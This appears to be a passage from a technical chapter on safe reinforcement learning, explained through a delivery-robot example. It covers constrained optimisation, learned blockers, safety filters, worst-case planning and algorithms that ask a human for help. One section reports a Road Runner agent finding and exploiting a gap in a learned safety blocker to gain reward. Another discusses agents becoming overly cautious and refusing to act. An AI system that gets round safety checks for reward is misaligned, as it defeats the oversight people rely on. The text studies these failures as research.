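An owner who can't assign a penalty to a fall may still be able to say how many falls are acceptable. Suppose the limit is one fall in 20 trips. If the robot takes the short route on a share $q$ of its trips, it falls on $0.1q$ of them and has an average return of $2 + 3.2q$. The best policy within the limit is $q = 0.5$, with a return of 3.6.

Algorithms usually find such policies by adjusting a penalty automatically. They maximise the average return $J_r$ minus a penalty on the average cost $J_c$, and update the size of the penalty after each batch of trips:

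$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \eta \,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the limit, $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment, and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time.

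For the delivery robot, the right multiplier is again 32. Below 32, the short route scores higher, so the robot always takes it and falls on a tenth of its trips, which raises $\lambda$. Above 32, the robot always takes the long route, and $\lambda$ decreases. At exactly 32, the routes score the same, so the penalised reward doesn't favour an even split of trips over any other.

A neural network's behaviour also takes time to change, so the multiplier tends to overshoot. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how policies then alternate between breaking the limit and being too cautious. A developer who stopped training at the wrong moment could get a robot that goes past the stairs every time. The paper proposes adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, and using a separate multiplier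 for each state.

Even if training works perfectly, the robot in this example goes past the stairwell on half its trips and falls about 50 times in 1,000 trips. A limit on average cost restricts how often the agent can enter unsafe states but doesn't forbid any of them.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, each with three difficulty levels. It counted an algorithm as safe in a setting if the average cost was below 25 per episode. By this measure, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 settings, and PPO with a fixed penalty was safe in 50%. Where each step of contact with an obstacle costs 1, an agent could touch obstacles on 24 steps of every episode and still count as safe.

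PPO-Lagrangian's safety also came with low rewards. It had the highest reward of any safe method in only two settings, compared with eight for P3O, which was safe in 71% of settings. Poor tuning may explain some of this. In one task, limiting how far each update could change the policy roughly tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward. Learning from camera images was a more serious problem. On five of the eight tasks, no method tested learned anything useful from images, not even ordinary PPO, which has no safety limit.

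### When no unsafe state is acceptable

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in tasks such as working near people. They replace the limit on expected cost with an absolute constraint, under which the agent must never enter an unsafe state:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } c(s_t) > 0\big] = 0$$

Because costs can't be negative, an algorithm designed for expected costs can in principle enforce this with a limit of zero. In practice, a zero limit works badly with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which can rise but never fall because the average cost is never below the limit. If the agent still occasionally touches an obstacle, $\lambda$ keeps growing and the task reward matters less and less. Wagner and colleagues observe that the results then depend heavily on the multiplier's initial value.

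Their own method, SB-TRPO, divides each update between safety and reward. It works out how much a small change to the policy could reduce the cost, requires 75% of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They compared it with ten other methods, all with a limit of zero. One of these, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), ignores the reward whenever it is over the limit. In the table, "safe reward" is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero:

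| Method | Point Goal: episodes without a violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Car Goal: episodes without a violation | Car Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 45% | 1.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 82% | −0.7 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 66% | 1.4 |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise here, but it still broke the rule in about a third of episodes. Even the safest method in the study broke it in more than a tenth of episodes on these two tasks, and its safe reward was negative. The agents also received the true cost at every step, so using a cost model learned from a person's answers would introduce further errors.

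Wagner and colleagues also tried raising the cost limit to 15 for the other methods, but that didn't help much either. On the easier tasks, the agents became less safe without earning much more reward. The researchers recommend combining their method with additional safeguards once the agent is in use.

### Planning with a learned simulator

An agent with a simulator can try out its options before it acts. In model predictive control, it imagines many sequences of actions, carries out the beginning of the best one, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. ReQueST's agent worked this way in Rahtz and colleagues' 3D arenas. At each planning step $t$, the computer generated 128 random action sequences $A^1, \dots, A^{128}$, each 100 steps long, and chose the one with the highest predicted return:

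$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A^n} \; \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1} \; \hat r\big(\hat o^{\,n}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $\hat o^{\,n}_{t+k}$ is the image the simulator predicts $k$ steps ahead if the agent follows sequence $A^n$, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward. Each sequence began with a random number of turns in one direction, followed by forward movement. The agent carried out the first 50 actions of the chosen sequence, which took a little under a second of game time, and then the computer generated 128 new sequences.

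This method needs no policy training, so the agent can use a corrected reward model straight away. Mistakes are also easier to diagnose. When an agent turned away from an apple in plain view, the researchers looked through the sequences it hadn't chosen. One of them led to the apple, but the reward model hadn't responded to it, so the fault lay in the reward model, not the search.

The main practical drawback was computing time. Even with 50 machines working in parallel, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes. That is too slow for a delivery robot moving through a corridor, although faster computers and simulators would help.

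The number of steps the agent looks ahead, its horizon, affects safety as well as speed. Suppose a fall costs the delivery robot 40 points on top of the failed delivery, so the long route is slightly better. The predicted returns depend on the horizon:

| Horizon | Short route | Long route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 steps | 1.2 | −4 | −4 |
| 8 steps | 1.2 | 2 | −8 |

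With a two-step horizon, the robot can predict the fall but not the delivery, so it avoids the stairwell but has no reason to set off. With four steps, it can predict a delivery only on the short route, so it goes past the stairs. It needs an eight-step horizon to choose correctly. Looking further ahead can therefore make an agent less safe if the longer horizon includes the reward for the dangerous option but not for the safe one. An estimate of the return beyond the horizon would help, but the agent would have to learn it. Rahtz and colleagues chose their horizon by testing different settings, but didn't report how shorter ones affected safety.

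The simulator also has to predict the accident. Rahtz and colleagues simulated one future for each action sequence. If a simulator always predicts the most likely future, it will never predict that the delivery robot falls, because nine trips in ten past the stairs are safe. The short route then scores 6, however large the penalty for falling. Simulating each route several times helps only if the outcomes vary realistically, and even then, 20 simulated trips past the stairs have a 12% chance of including no fall.

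When a planner simply adds up rewards, a large enough bonus can outweigh the learned penalty for unsafe states, as it can any other penalty. In the 3D arenas, the reward model gave a step near the edge about −1, while the hand-written bonus for eating an apple was +100, so the planner would take quite a few steps near the edge to reach an apple. The finished agent still fell only rarely, but the formula didn't rule out falls.

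### A learned blocker

A penalty changes which actions the agent prefers, whereas a blocker prevents it from taking certain actions. Abel and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a human checks every action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues tested this with real people on three Atari games, then trained a program to take over the checking.

Two of the researchers supervised the agents for about 4.5 hours, slowing the games down so they could keep up. When an agent was about to cause a catastrophe, they substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned from the recorded decisions which actions to stop. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in the data, accepting that it would also stop some harmless actions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

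Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker eliminated them in two of the three:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

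The agents still learned to play well and scored better than those trained with penalties alone. The Blocker kept stopping forbidden moves after the agent had forgotten to avoid them, so forgetting was no longer dangerous. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level and collect more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably seen few examples of that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

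The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Checking a person's labels can be a very good use of time. The episode also shows that an agent will tend to find a blocker's mistakes whenever they lead to more reward, even if the blocker is accurate on ordinary behaviour.

### The cost of human supervision

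Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human needs to spend supervising as:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the human has to view per catastrophic example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

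The total grows quickly as accidents become rarer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, they estimated at least a year.

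A careful agent is therefore a poor source of training data for a blocker. The researchers suggest seeking out catastrophes deliberately, including in simulation. ReQueST could do this by searching for imagined trajectories with low predicted reward.

All three games also had catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the supervisor only had to recognise what was about to happen and didn't need to be good at the game. Blocking at the last moment would suit a slow robot approaching a stairwell. A fast robot might need to brake several metres earlier, so its blocker would have to recognise danger while the stairs still looked far away.

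### Training the agent with its filter

The Blocker does the same job as the safety filters that Nakamura and colleagues used with robot arms. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters leave an action unchanged while the estimated safety margin is large enough and override it completely otherwise.

Adding a filter to an agent that has already been trained can work badly. Suppose the delivery robot learned to take the short route, and a filter now stops it at the stairwell. The robot may propose the same step repeatedly and never deliver the parcel. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that earlier studies found such repeated attempts in agents unaware of their filter. It proposes training the agent with the filter in place, and argues that the agent can then learn the task separately from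 safety and still reach the best safe performance. The delivery robot would learn to take the long route, because going towards the stairs would not lead to a delivery during training.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment for a similar reason. Its filter searches for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it can't find a safe action. The agent learns strategies that don't trigger unnecessary overrides.

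The learning algorithm also has to record the action the robot carried out. Suppose the robot proposes going past the stairs, but the filter turns it round and it delivers by the long route, for a return of 2. The algorithm should credit that return to turning round. If it credited the proposal instead, it would learn that heading for the stairs is worth 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends estimating values from the action the robot carried out. It also warns that an agent trained this way may come to rely on the filter, and suggests adding a training signal that teaches it to propose safe actions itself.

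Proofs about ideal filters don't automatically apply to learned ones. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its theoretical result doesn't guarantee that the deployed system is safe. Its training keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe behaviour so that the filter still recognises them as the agent improves. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found fewer failures when its training data deliberately over-represented failed trajectories.

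A filter can also push a robot into situations it never practised. A filter that only brakes avoids this by keeping the robot on a familiar path, but it can't get the robot round an obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead takes robots that follow language instructions and trains them on demonstrations that complete the same task by different paths, so that they can continue after the filter has moved them off course.

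### Preparing for the worst reward

All of these methods can fail if the learned reward is wrong. A more cautious agent can consider every reward function that fits what it knows and choose the policy with the best worst-case result. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, do this using the behaviour of an expert:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{w \in W} \; J_w(\pi) \qquad\qquad W = \Big\{ w : J_w(\pi_E) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_w(\pi') - \varepsilon \Big\}$$

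Here $J_w(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $w$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The set $W$ contains every reward function under which the expert's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return.

In Huang and colleagues' example, there are two routes and two possible reward functions. The expert takes the top route:

| Route | Return under reward A | Return under reward B | Worst case |
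|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If $\varepsilon = 25$, both reward functions are possible, because the expert loses only 20 under reward B. The cautious agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. An agent that was 80% sure of reward A and maximised its expected return would take the top route, which is worth 94 on average.

The difference is larger for the delivery robot. Suppose again that a fall is either harmless or carries a further penalty of 200 points, so the short route is worth either 5.2 or −14.8. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to the penalty, the short route has an expected return of 3.2, and the robot takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route.

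Finding the worst case exactly can take a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues also give a faster method based on repeated play. In each round, the agent finds a good policy for the reward functions chosen so far, while an imaginary opponent chooses the reward function under which the agent's past policies do worst. Small random changes keep either side from overreacting. After $T$ rounds, the agent picks one of its policies at random. Its shortfall from the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

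They tested this in a grid where the expert had crossed four types of terrain. In a larger grid with a fifth type, the agent avoided the new terrain completely. The expert's behaviour gave no information about that terrain, so the worst possible reward for it was always very low.

The main objection to this approach is that an agent that assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar may avoid harmless things or stop acting altogether. Suppose builders lay a new carpet on the long route, and the robot can't rule out a penalty of up to 20 points for crossing it. The worst-case return is then −18 for the long route and −14.8 for the short one. Standing still for an eight-step episode gives a return of −8, which is better than either, so the robot stays in the depot.

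Huang and colleagues' other experiment shows a milder form of excessive caution. An agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block on one side and a yellow one on the other. One expert had shown that the blue block was worth avoiding, but the agent avoided both. After the researchers added an expert who had moved freely past the yellow block, the agent used that side too. More information can reduce this caution, and asking a person about the carpet might be enough to get the delivery robot moving again.

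Planning for the worst case doesn't protect the agent from dangers that its description of the world leaves out. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward depends on a known list of features, such as terrain types. If the agent's list describes both a stairwell and a corridor as "hard floor", every reward function it considers will assign both the same reward.

### Trading caution against reward

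*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method meant to make an agent cautious without stopping it from acting. The agent is given the task reward but not the safety rules. It learns from people's safe demonstrations and its own experience.

A neural network estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state is like those in the demonstrations. SafeQIL in effect combines the task reward $r$ with a penalty for unfamiliar states:

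$$R = \phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1 - \phi(s)\big) \ln \phi(s)$$

If the task reward is 1, a familiar state with $\phi = 0.9$ gives about 0.89, while an unfamiliar one with $\phi = 0.1$ gives about −1.97. The agent can still enter an unfamiliar state if this leads to enough reward later. To curb over-optimism, SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the closest demonstrated behaviour. If the agent estimates that a delivery through a new door is worth 5.2, but the nearest demonstrated route is worth 2, training pushes the estimate for the door down towards 2.

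Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from people using a keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which infers the safety rules explicitly, and an agent that ignored safety. The table gives the average reward, followed by the safety cost:

| Task | Ignores safety | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
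| Point Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with the agent that ignored safety, but earned much less reward. In Point Goal, it reduced the cost by 30% and earned about four-fifths less reward. In the two Car tasks, its average reward was negative. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, but earned even less reward in the Car tasks.

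It isn't clear how much the limit on optimistic estimates helped. Without it, the average cost in Point Goal was lower (29.0 instead of 34.2), though it varied much more between runs. Each result comes from only three runs, and the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost in Car Button was larger than the average.

The human demonstrators had no safety violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. In Car Push, they earned five times as much as the agent that ignored safety. So SafeQIL could have kept most of the reward it lost in the two Car tasks without being less safe, but it hadn't learned how to do those tasks safely. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that it can be too cautious or not cautious enough in states the demonstrations cover poorly.

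## Deciding when the agent must ask for help

An agent in a state that its training data covers poorly can stop and ask a person instead of guessing, provided that it recognises the situation in time and somebody is there to answer. Asking at every step would be safest, but then the agent would save the person little work. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove how few questions are enough.

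### Small risks over many steps

Suppose the delivery robot has a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident at every step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37% ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), and it has almost no chance of surviving an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps. For a 99% chance of surviving the shift, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 2.9 million.

No fixed risk per step is low enough for an agent that runs indefinitely. Even a risk of $1/T$ per step over $T$ steps is too high, because the chance of staying safe throughout, $(1 - 1/T)^T$, is only about 37% when $T$ is large. For the total risk to approach zero, the risk per step has to shrink faster than $1/T$. An agent that asks fewer questions over time has to achieve this with less and less supervision.

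### Acting only where every rule agrees

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes a method that keeps risk from accumulating by allowing no unsafe actions. Its example is a cleaning robot that must not roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's belongings. Between episodes, the owner answers questions about whether a particular action is safe in a particular state, so nobody has to watch the robot while it works.

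Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible safety rules. Each rule $f$ classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. After a set of answers $\mathcal{D}$, SABRE keeps only the rules that match all of them:

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D}) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : f(s,a) = c \text{ for every answer } (s,a,c) \text{ in } \mathcal{D} \}$$

The agent may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe. If they disagree, it asks the expert. It also needs one policy that is known to be safe from the start, such as standing still, so that it always has something it can do.

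Imagine a corridor with ten positions and a stairwell that begins just past one of them. There are ten possible rules, one for each location of the edge. If the edge is at position 6, stepping forward is safe from positions 1 to 5 and unsafe from position 6. The robot starts at position 1 and doesn't know where the edge is:

| Answers so far about stepping forward | Possible edges | Furthest position the robot may visit |
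|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| Safe from 1 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| Safe from 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| Safe from 1 to 5, unsafe from 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot needs six questions. If it could ask about any position, it would need at most four, because each question could halve the possibilities. But SABRE can ask only about states the agent has already observed, because a state may be a camera image and nobody knows in advance what all the images will look like. An agent with a reliable simulator could avoid this restriction by asking about imagined states, as ReQueST does.

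The rules still save questions when the robot starts in different places. If it starts one episode at position 5, a single "safe" there rules out the first five edges, so it needs only one more question, at position 6.

An agent that pursued only the task reward might rarely visit the states where a question would help. SABRE therefore gives the agent a temporary reward of 1 for each step in a state where the remaining rules disagree. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises this reward, choosing only among policies already known to be safe. The agent runs the resulting policy for a batch of episodes, the owner labels the disputed actions, and the cycle repeats. The agent learns the real task at the end, again using only policies known to be safe.

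### The guarantee and the number of labels

Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action, either during training or afterwards. This holds with certainty, because the true rule is always among those that remain and the agent acts only where they all agree. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its final policy also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of labels is at most:

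$$A \, H^2 \, d_{\Pi} \, d_{\theta}^2 \, d_{\mathrm{VC}} \, \log(1/\varepsilon) \, \log(1/\delta)$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the largest number of cases that the class of rules can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for a single edge on a line. The constant $d_{\Pi}$ describes how many policies it takes to cover everywhere a safe policy can go, and $d_{\theta}$ describes how widely nearly correct rules can still disagree.

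The bound on labels is attractive because it grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the number of labels, while the bound on episodes rises at least a hundredfold. SABRE therefore saves the owner's time by using a great deal of robot time.

The proof first bounds the reward the agent loses by being cautious. This loss occurs only if the best safe policy would pass through a disputed state, so it is at most $H$ times the probability that a safe policy meets one. Each batch of labels at least halves the current policy's chance of meeting a disputed state, until that chance is negligible. Once it is negligible for every policy known to be safe, the agent can go one step further into the episode, much as each "safe" answer lets the robot move one position along the corridor. After $H$ rounds, the agent has covered the whole episode.

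Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with four actions and five steps per episode. The agent could learn little about safety on a high-reward path and more on a low-reward one. Over 7,000 episodes in each of five runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions and reached almost the best possible return. Ordinary PPO reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions. SABRE asked about only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, a few hundred at most. A program supplied the answers, and the true rule belonged to the class that SABRE was considering, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without testing its assumptions.

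### A car one metre from a wall

SABRE's requirement for a policy that is safe in every state is hard to meet because some states have no safe action. Standing still may be safe for a robot moving at walking pace, but Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that even a Formula One driver has no safe action in a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. Asking for help at that point would be useless, because the agent needed to slow down earlier, when driving on still looked safe.

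Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore requires that, with high probability, every action from now until the end of the episode will be safe:

$$\Pr\big[g(s_{\tau}, a_{\tau}) = 1 \ \text{ for all } \tau \text{ from } t \text{ to } T\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. The designer supplies a cautious reference policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, which limits how much the state can change in one step. The further the agent departs from this policy, the more the state may change and the larger the safety margin it needs. In the driving example, the car can therefore speed up only where it is confident there is plenty of room.

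Unlike SABRE, LoBiSaRL allows for random errors in the labels. But the designer must describe each state and action in a way that lets a simple formula predict safety, and this description must change smoothly as the car moves.

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that SABRE and LoBiSaRL can both explore with few or no unsafe actions. It also describes methods that need no safety labels because they treat reversible behaviour as safe, but these still tend to break the rules, particularly early in training.

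### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, permit some risk but count all of it. At each step, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, assuming there has been none so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all $T$ steps. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

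$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The mentor's policy is $\pi^m$. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

The agent never observes the payoffs, since anyone can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's demonstrations. These aren't safety comments, so the agent needs some way to infer which other actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice transfers between similar situations, which they call local generalisation:

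$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L \, \|x - x'\|$$

If the mentor turned left at one doorway, turning left at a nearly identical doorway should be almost as safe as doing whatever the mentor would do there. The constant $L$ sets how quickly the advice becomes unreliable with distance.

The researchers want both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general. If that share approaches zero, there are environments in which the agent's regret approaches 1 and it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never does.

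The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other. Within a section, the wrong action is riskiest in the middle and harmless at the edges, so neighbouring sections can have different right actions without violating local generalisation.

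If an agent takes 100 million steps and can ask 10,000 questions, with $L = 1$ and situations spread evenly over a line of length 1 divided into a million sections, it can ask about no more than 1% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and chooses wrongly on about 49.5 million steps. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 4 million, but these risks add up, and the agent's chance of survival is about $e^{-12.4}$, or 4 in a million.

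The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. If there were as many sections as steps, each would be so narrow that the agent would have a reasonable chance of surviving even if it made constant mistakes.

### Learning the mentor's policy

The situation improves if the agent knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues consider two versions of this assumption. In the first, the class is simple enough that a learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an opponent chooses the situations. In the second, the class needs only a finite VC dimension, but the situations must be partly random, so that an opponent can't pick exactly the ones the learner handles badly.

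The algorithm learns the policy using a version of Hedge, a standard method. It gives every candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weight of candidates that disagree with the answer. At other times, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights. Before taking the action this candidate proposes, the agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is further away than a threshold $r$, the agent asks the mentor instead.

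Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. If the agent acts on advice from at most $r$ away, local generalisation limits the extra risk to $Lr$. For numbers between 0 and 1, the difference between two products is no larger than the sum of the differences between their factors, as long as each factor in the first is at least as large as its counterpart in the second. With $M$ mistakes, this gives:

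$$R_T \le M \times L \, r$$

If situations vary in only one dimension, $M$ grows like $T^{1/3}$ and the threshold shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this gives about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, or at most about 1% in total. The agent asks about $T^{5/6} = 100{,}000$ questions, or one every ten steps. Most are the random checks that Hedge needs. Far fewer are prompted by unfamiliar situations, because such questions with the same answer generally have to be at least $r$ apart, and only so many fit in a limited space.

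For a corridor where the right action changes only once, at a single boundary, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm with exact constants. It divides the corridor into short stretches, asks once in each and reuses the answer. After using a stretch many times, it splits the stretch in half and asks again, in case the boundary runs through it. In a corridor of length 1 with $L = 1$, one choice of settings guarantees a regret of at most 0.004 over a million steps with at most about 158,000 questions. Over 100 million steps, the limit on regret falls to 0.0004, and the limit on the share of steps with a question falls from about 16% to 5%.

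### When a mistake changes what comes next

This model has two important limitations for robots. It compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, but a robot that goes down the wrong corridor will face situations the mentor would have avoided. It also considers only survival, and a robot may survive by never leaving the depot, without doing any useful work.

In their 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same start. Their algorithm's average regret per step approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

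The regret splits into two parts. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. A robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs may have no action-based regret, but its state-based regret grows with every delivery it misses.

The proof bounds the state-based regret by reusing the earlier result. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The same guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the proof can replace the chance of survival with the chance of moving to particular states. If the agent's actions lead to nearly the same states as the mentor's at every step, the agent stays close to the mentor over the whole run. The regret in reward is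 then at most $T + 1$ times the earlier model's regret, measured by adding the payoffs instead of multiplying them. The earlier model's regret approaches zero, so the regret in reward grows more slowly than $T$.

The agent learns to do only about as well as the mentor. If the mentor always takes a needlessly long route, so will a successful agent. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier method by Vanessa Kosoy that can surpass a mentor who always acts safely and has some chance of choosing the best action. However, it assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

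The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of dimensions $n$ needed to describe a state. The sequel's bound is proportional to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps would ask on 3% of them if $n = 1$ and on 53% if $n = 10$. With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

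### A distance that tracks danger

A rule that the agent should ask for help in unfamiliar states is only as good as the agent's measure of familiarity. The sequel describes two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. They usually have similar cancer risks, so a doctor's advice about one is useful for the other. But if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat the spots as almost identical and wouldn't ask.

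The delivery robot faces such a jump at the top of the stairs, where driving forward is safe from one position and disastrous from another ten centimetres away. A new doormat changes thousands of pixels but creates no danger. An agent that measured distance in coordinates would not ask for help at the stairs, while one that measured it in pixels would keep asking about doormats.

In principle, a better description of the state would solve this by placing the two positions at the stairs far apart. The agent needs only accurate distances to states it has already asked about, not the description itself. But designing such a distance requires knowing roughly what makes a state dangerous, which the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

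Practical systems need a substitute, such as the disagreement of an ensemble or the novelty codes in RLSF. Another common method compares the features that a neural network computes from its input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this can detect unusual features but doesn't establish whether the input itself is unfamiliar. A network that learned to tell corridors from offices may compute the same features for a corridor whether or not there is an open hatch in the floor. The best way to measure distance between features also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

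### Wrong rules, wrong answers and late answers

SABRE's conclusions are certain only if the true rule is in the class of rules it considers. Suppose the corridor also has an open hatch just past position 3. The robot starts an episode at position 5, and the owner correctly says it can step forward. Every rule with a single edge then classifies positions 1 to 4 as safe, so the next time the robot starts at position 1, it drives into the hatch without asking. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on this assumption a major limitation.

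A larger class of rules could include the hatch. A class that allowed any combination of safe and unsafe positions would have 1,024 rules instead of ten, but then an answer about one position would reveal nothing about the others, and the robot would have to ask at every one. The designer therefore has to guess how regularly safe and unsafe states are arranged before the agent has asked anything.

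SABRE also assumes that every answer is correct. If the owner is distracted and says that stepping forward from position 6 is safe, SABRE permanently deletes the true rule and the robot falls. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that learn how to correct an expert's answers and which answers are worth requesting. Its guarantee includes the errors the agent makes while learning the corrections. That is reasonable when errors are tolerable, but a robot destroyed by a fall can't go on to learn that its owner tends to overlook hatches.

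The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model can be imperfect, but the guarantee is then weaker. If the mentor has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step, an agent with zero regret has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The researchers suggest that it may be better to avoid applications in which nobody can act almost perfectly safely.

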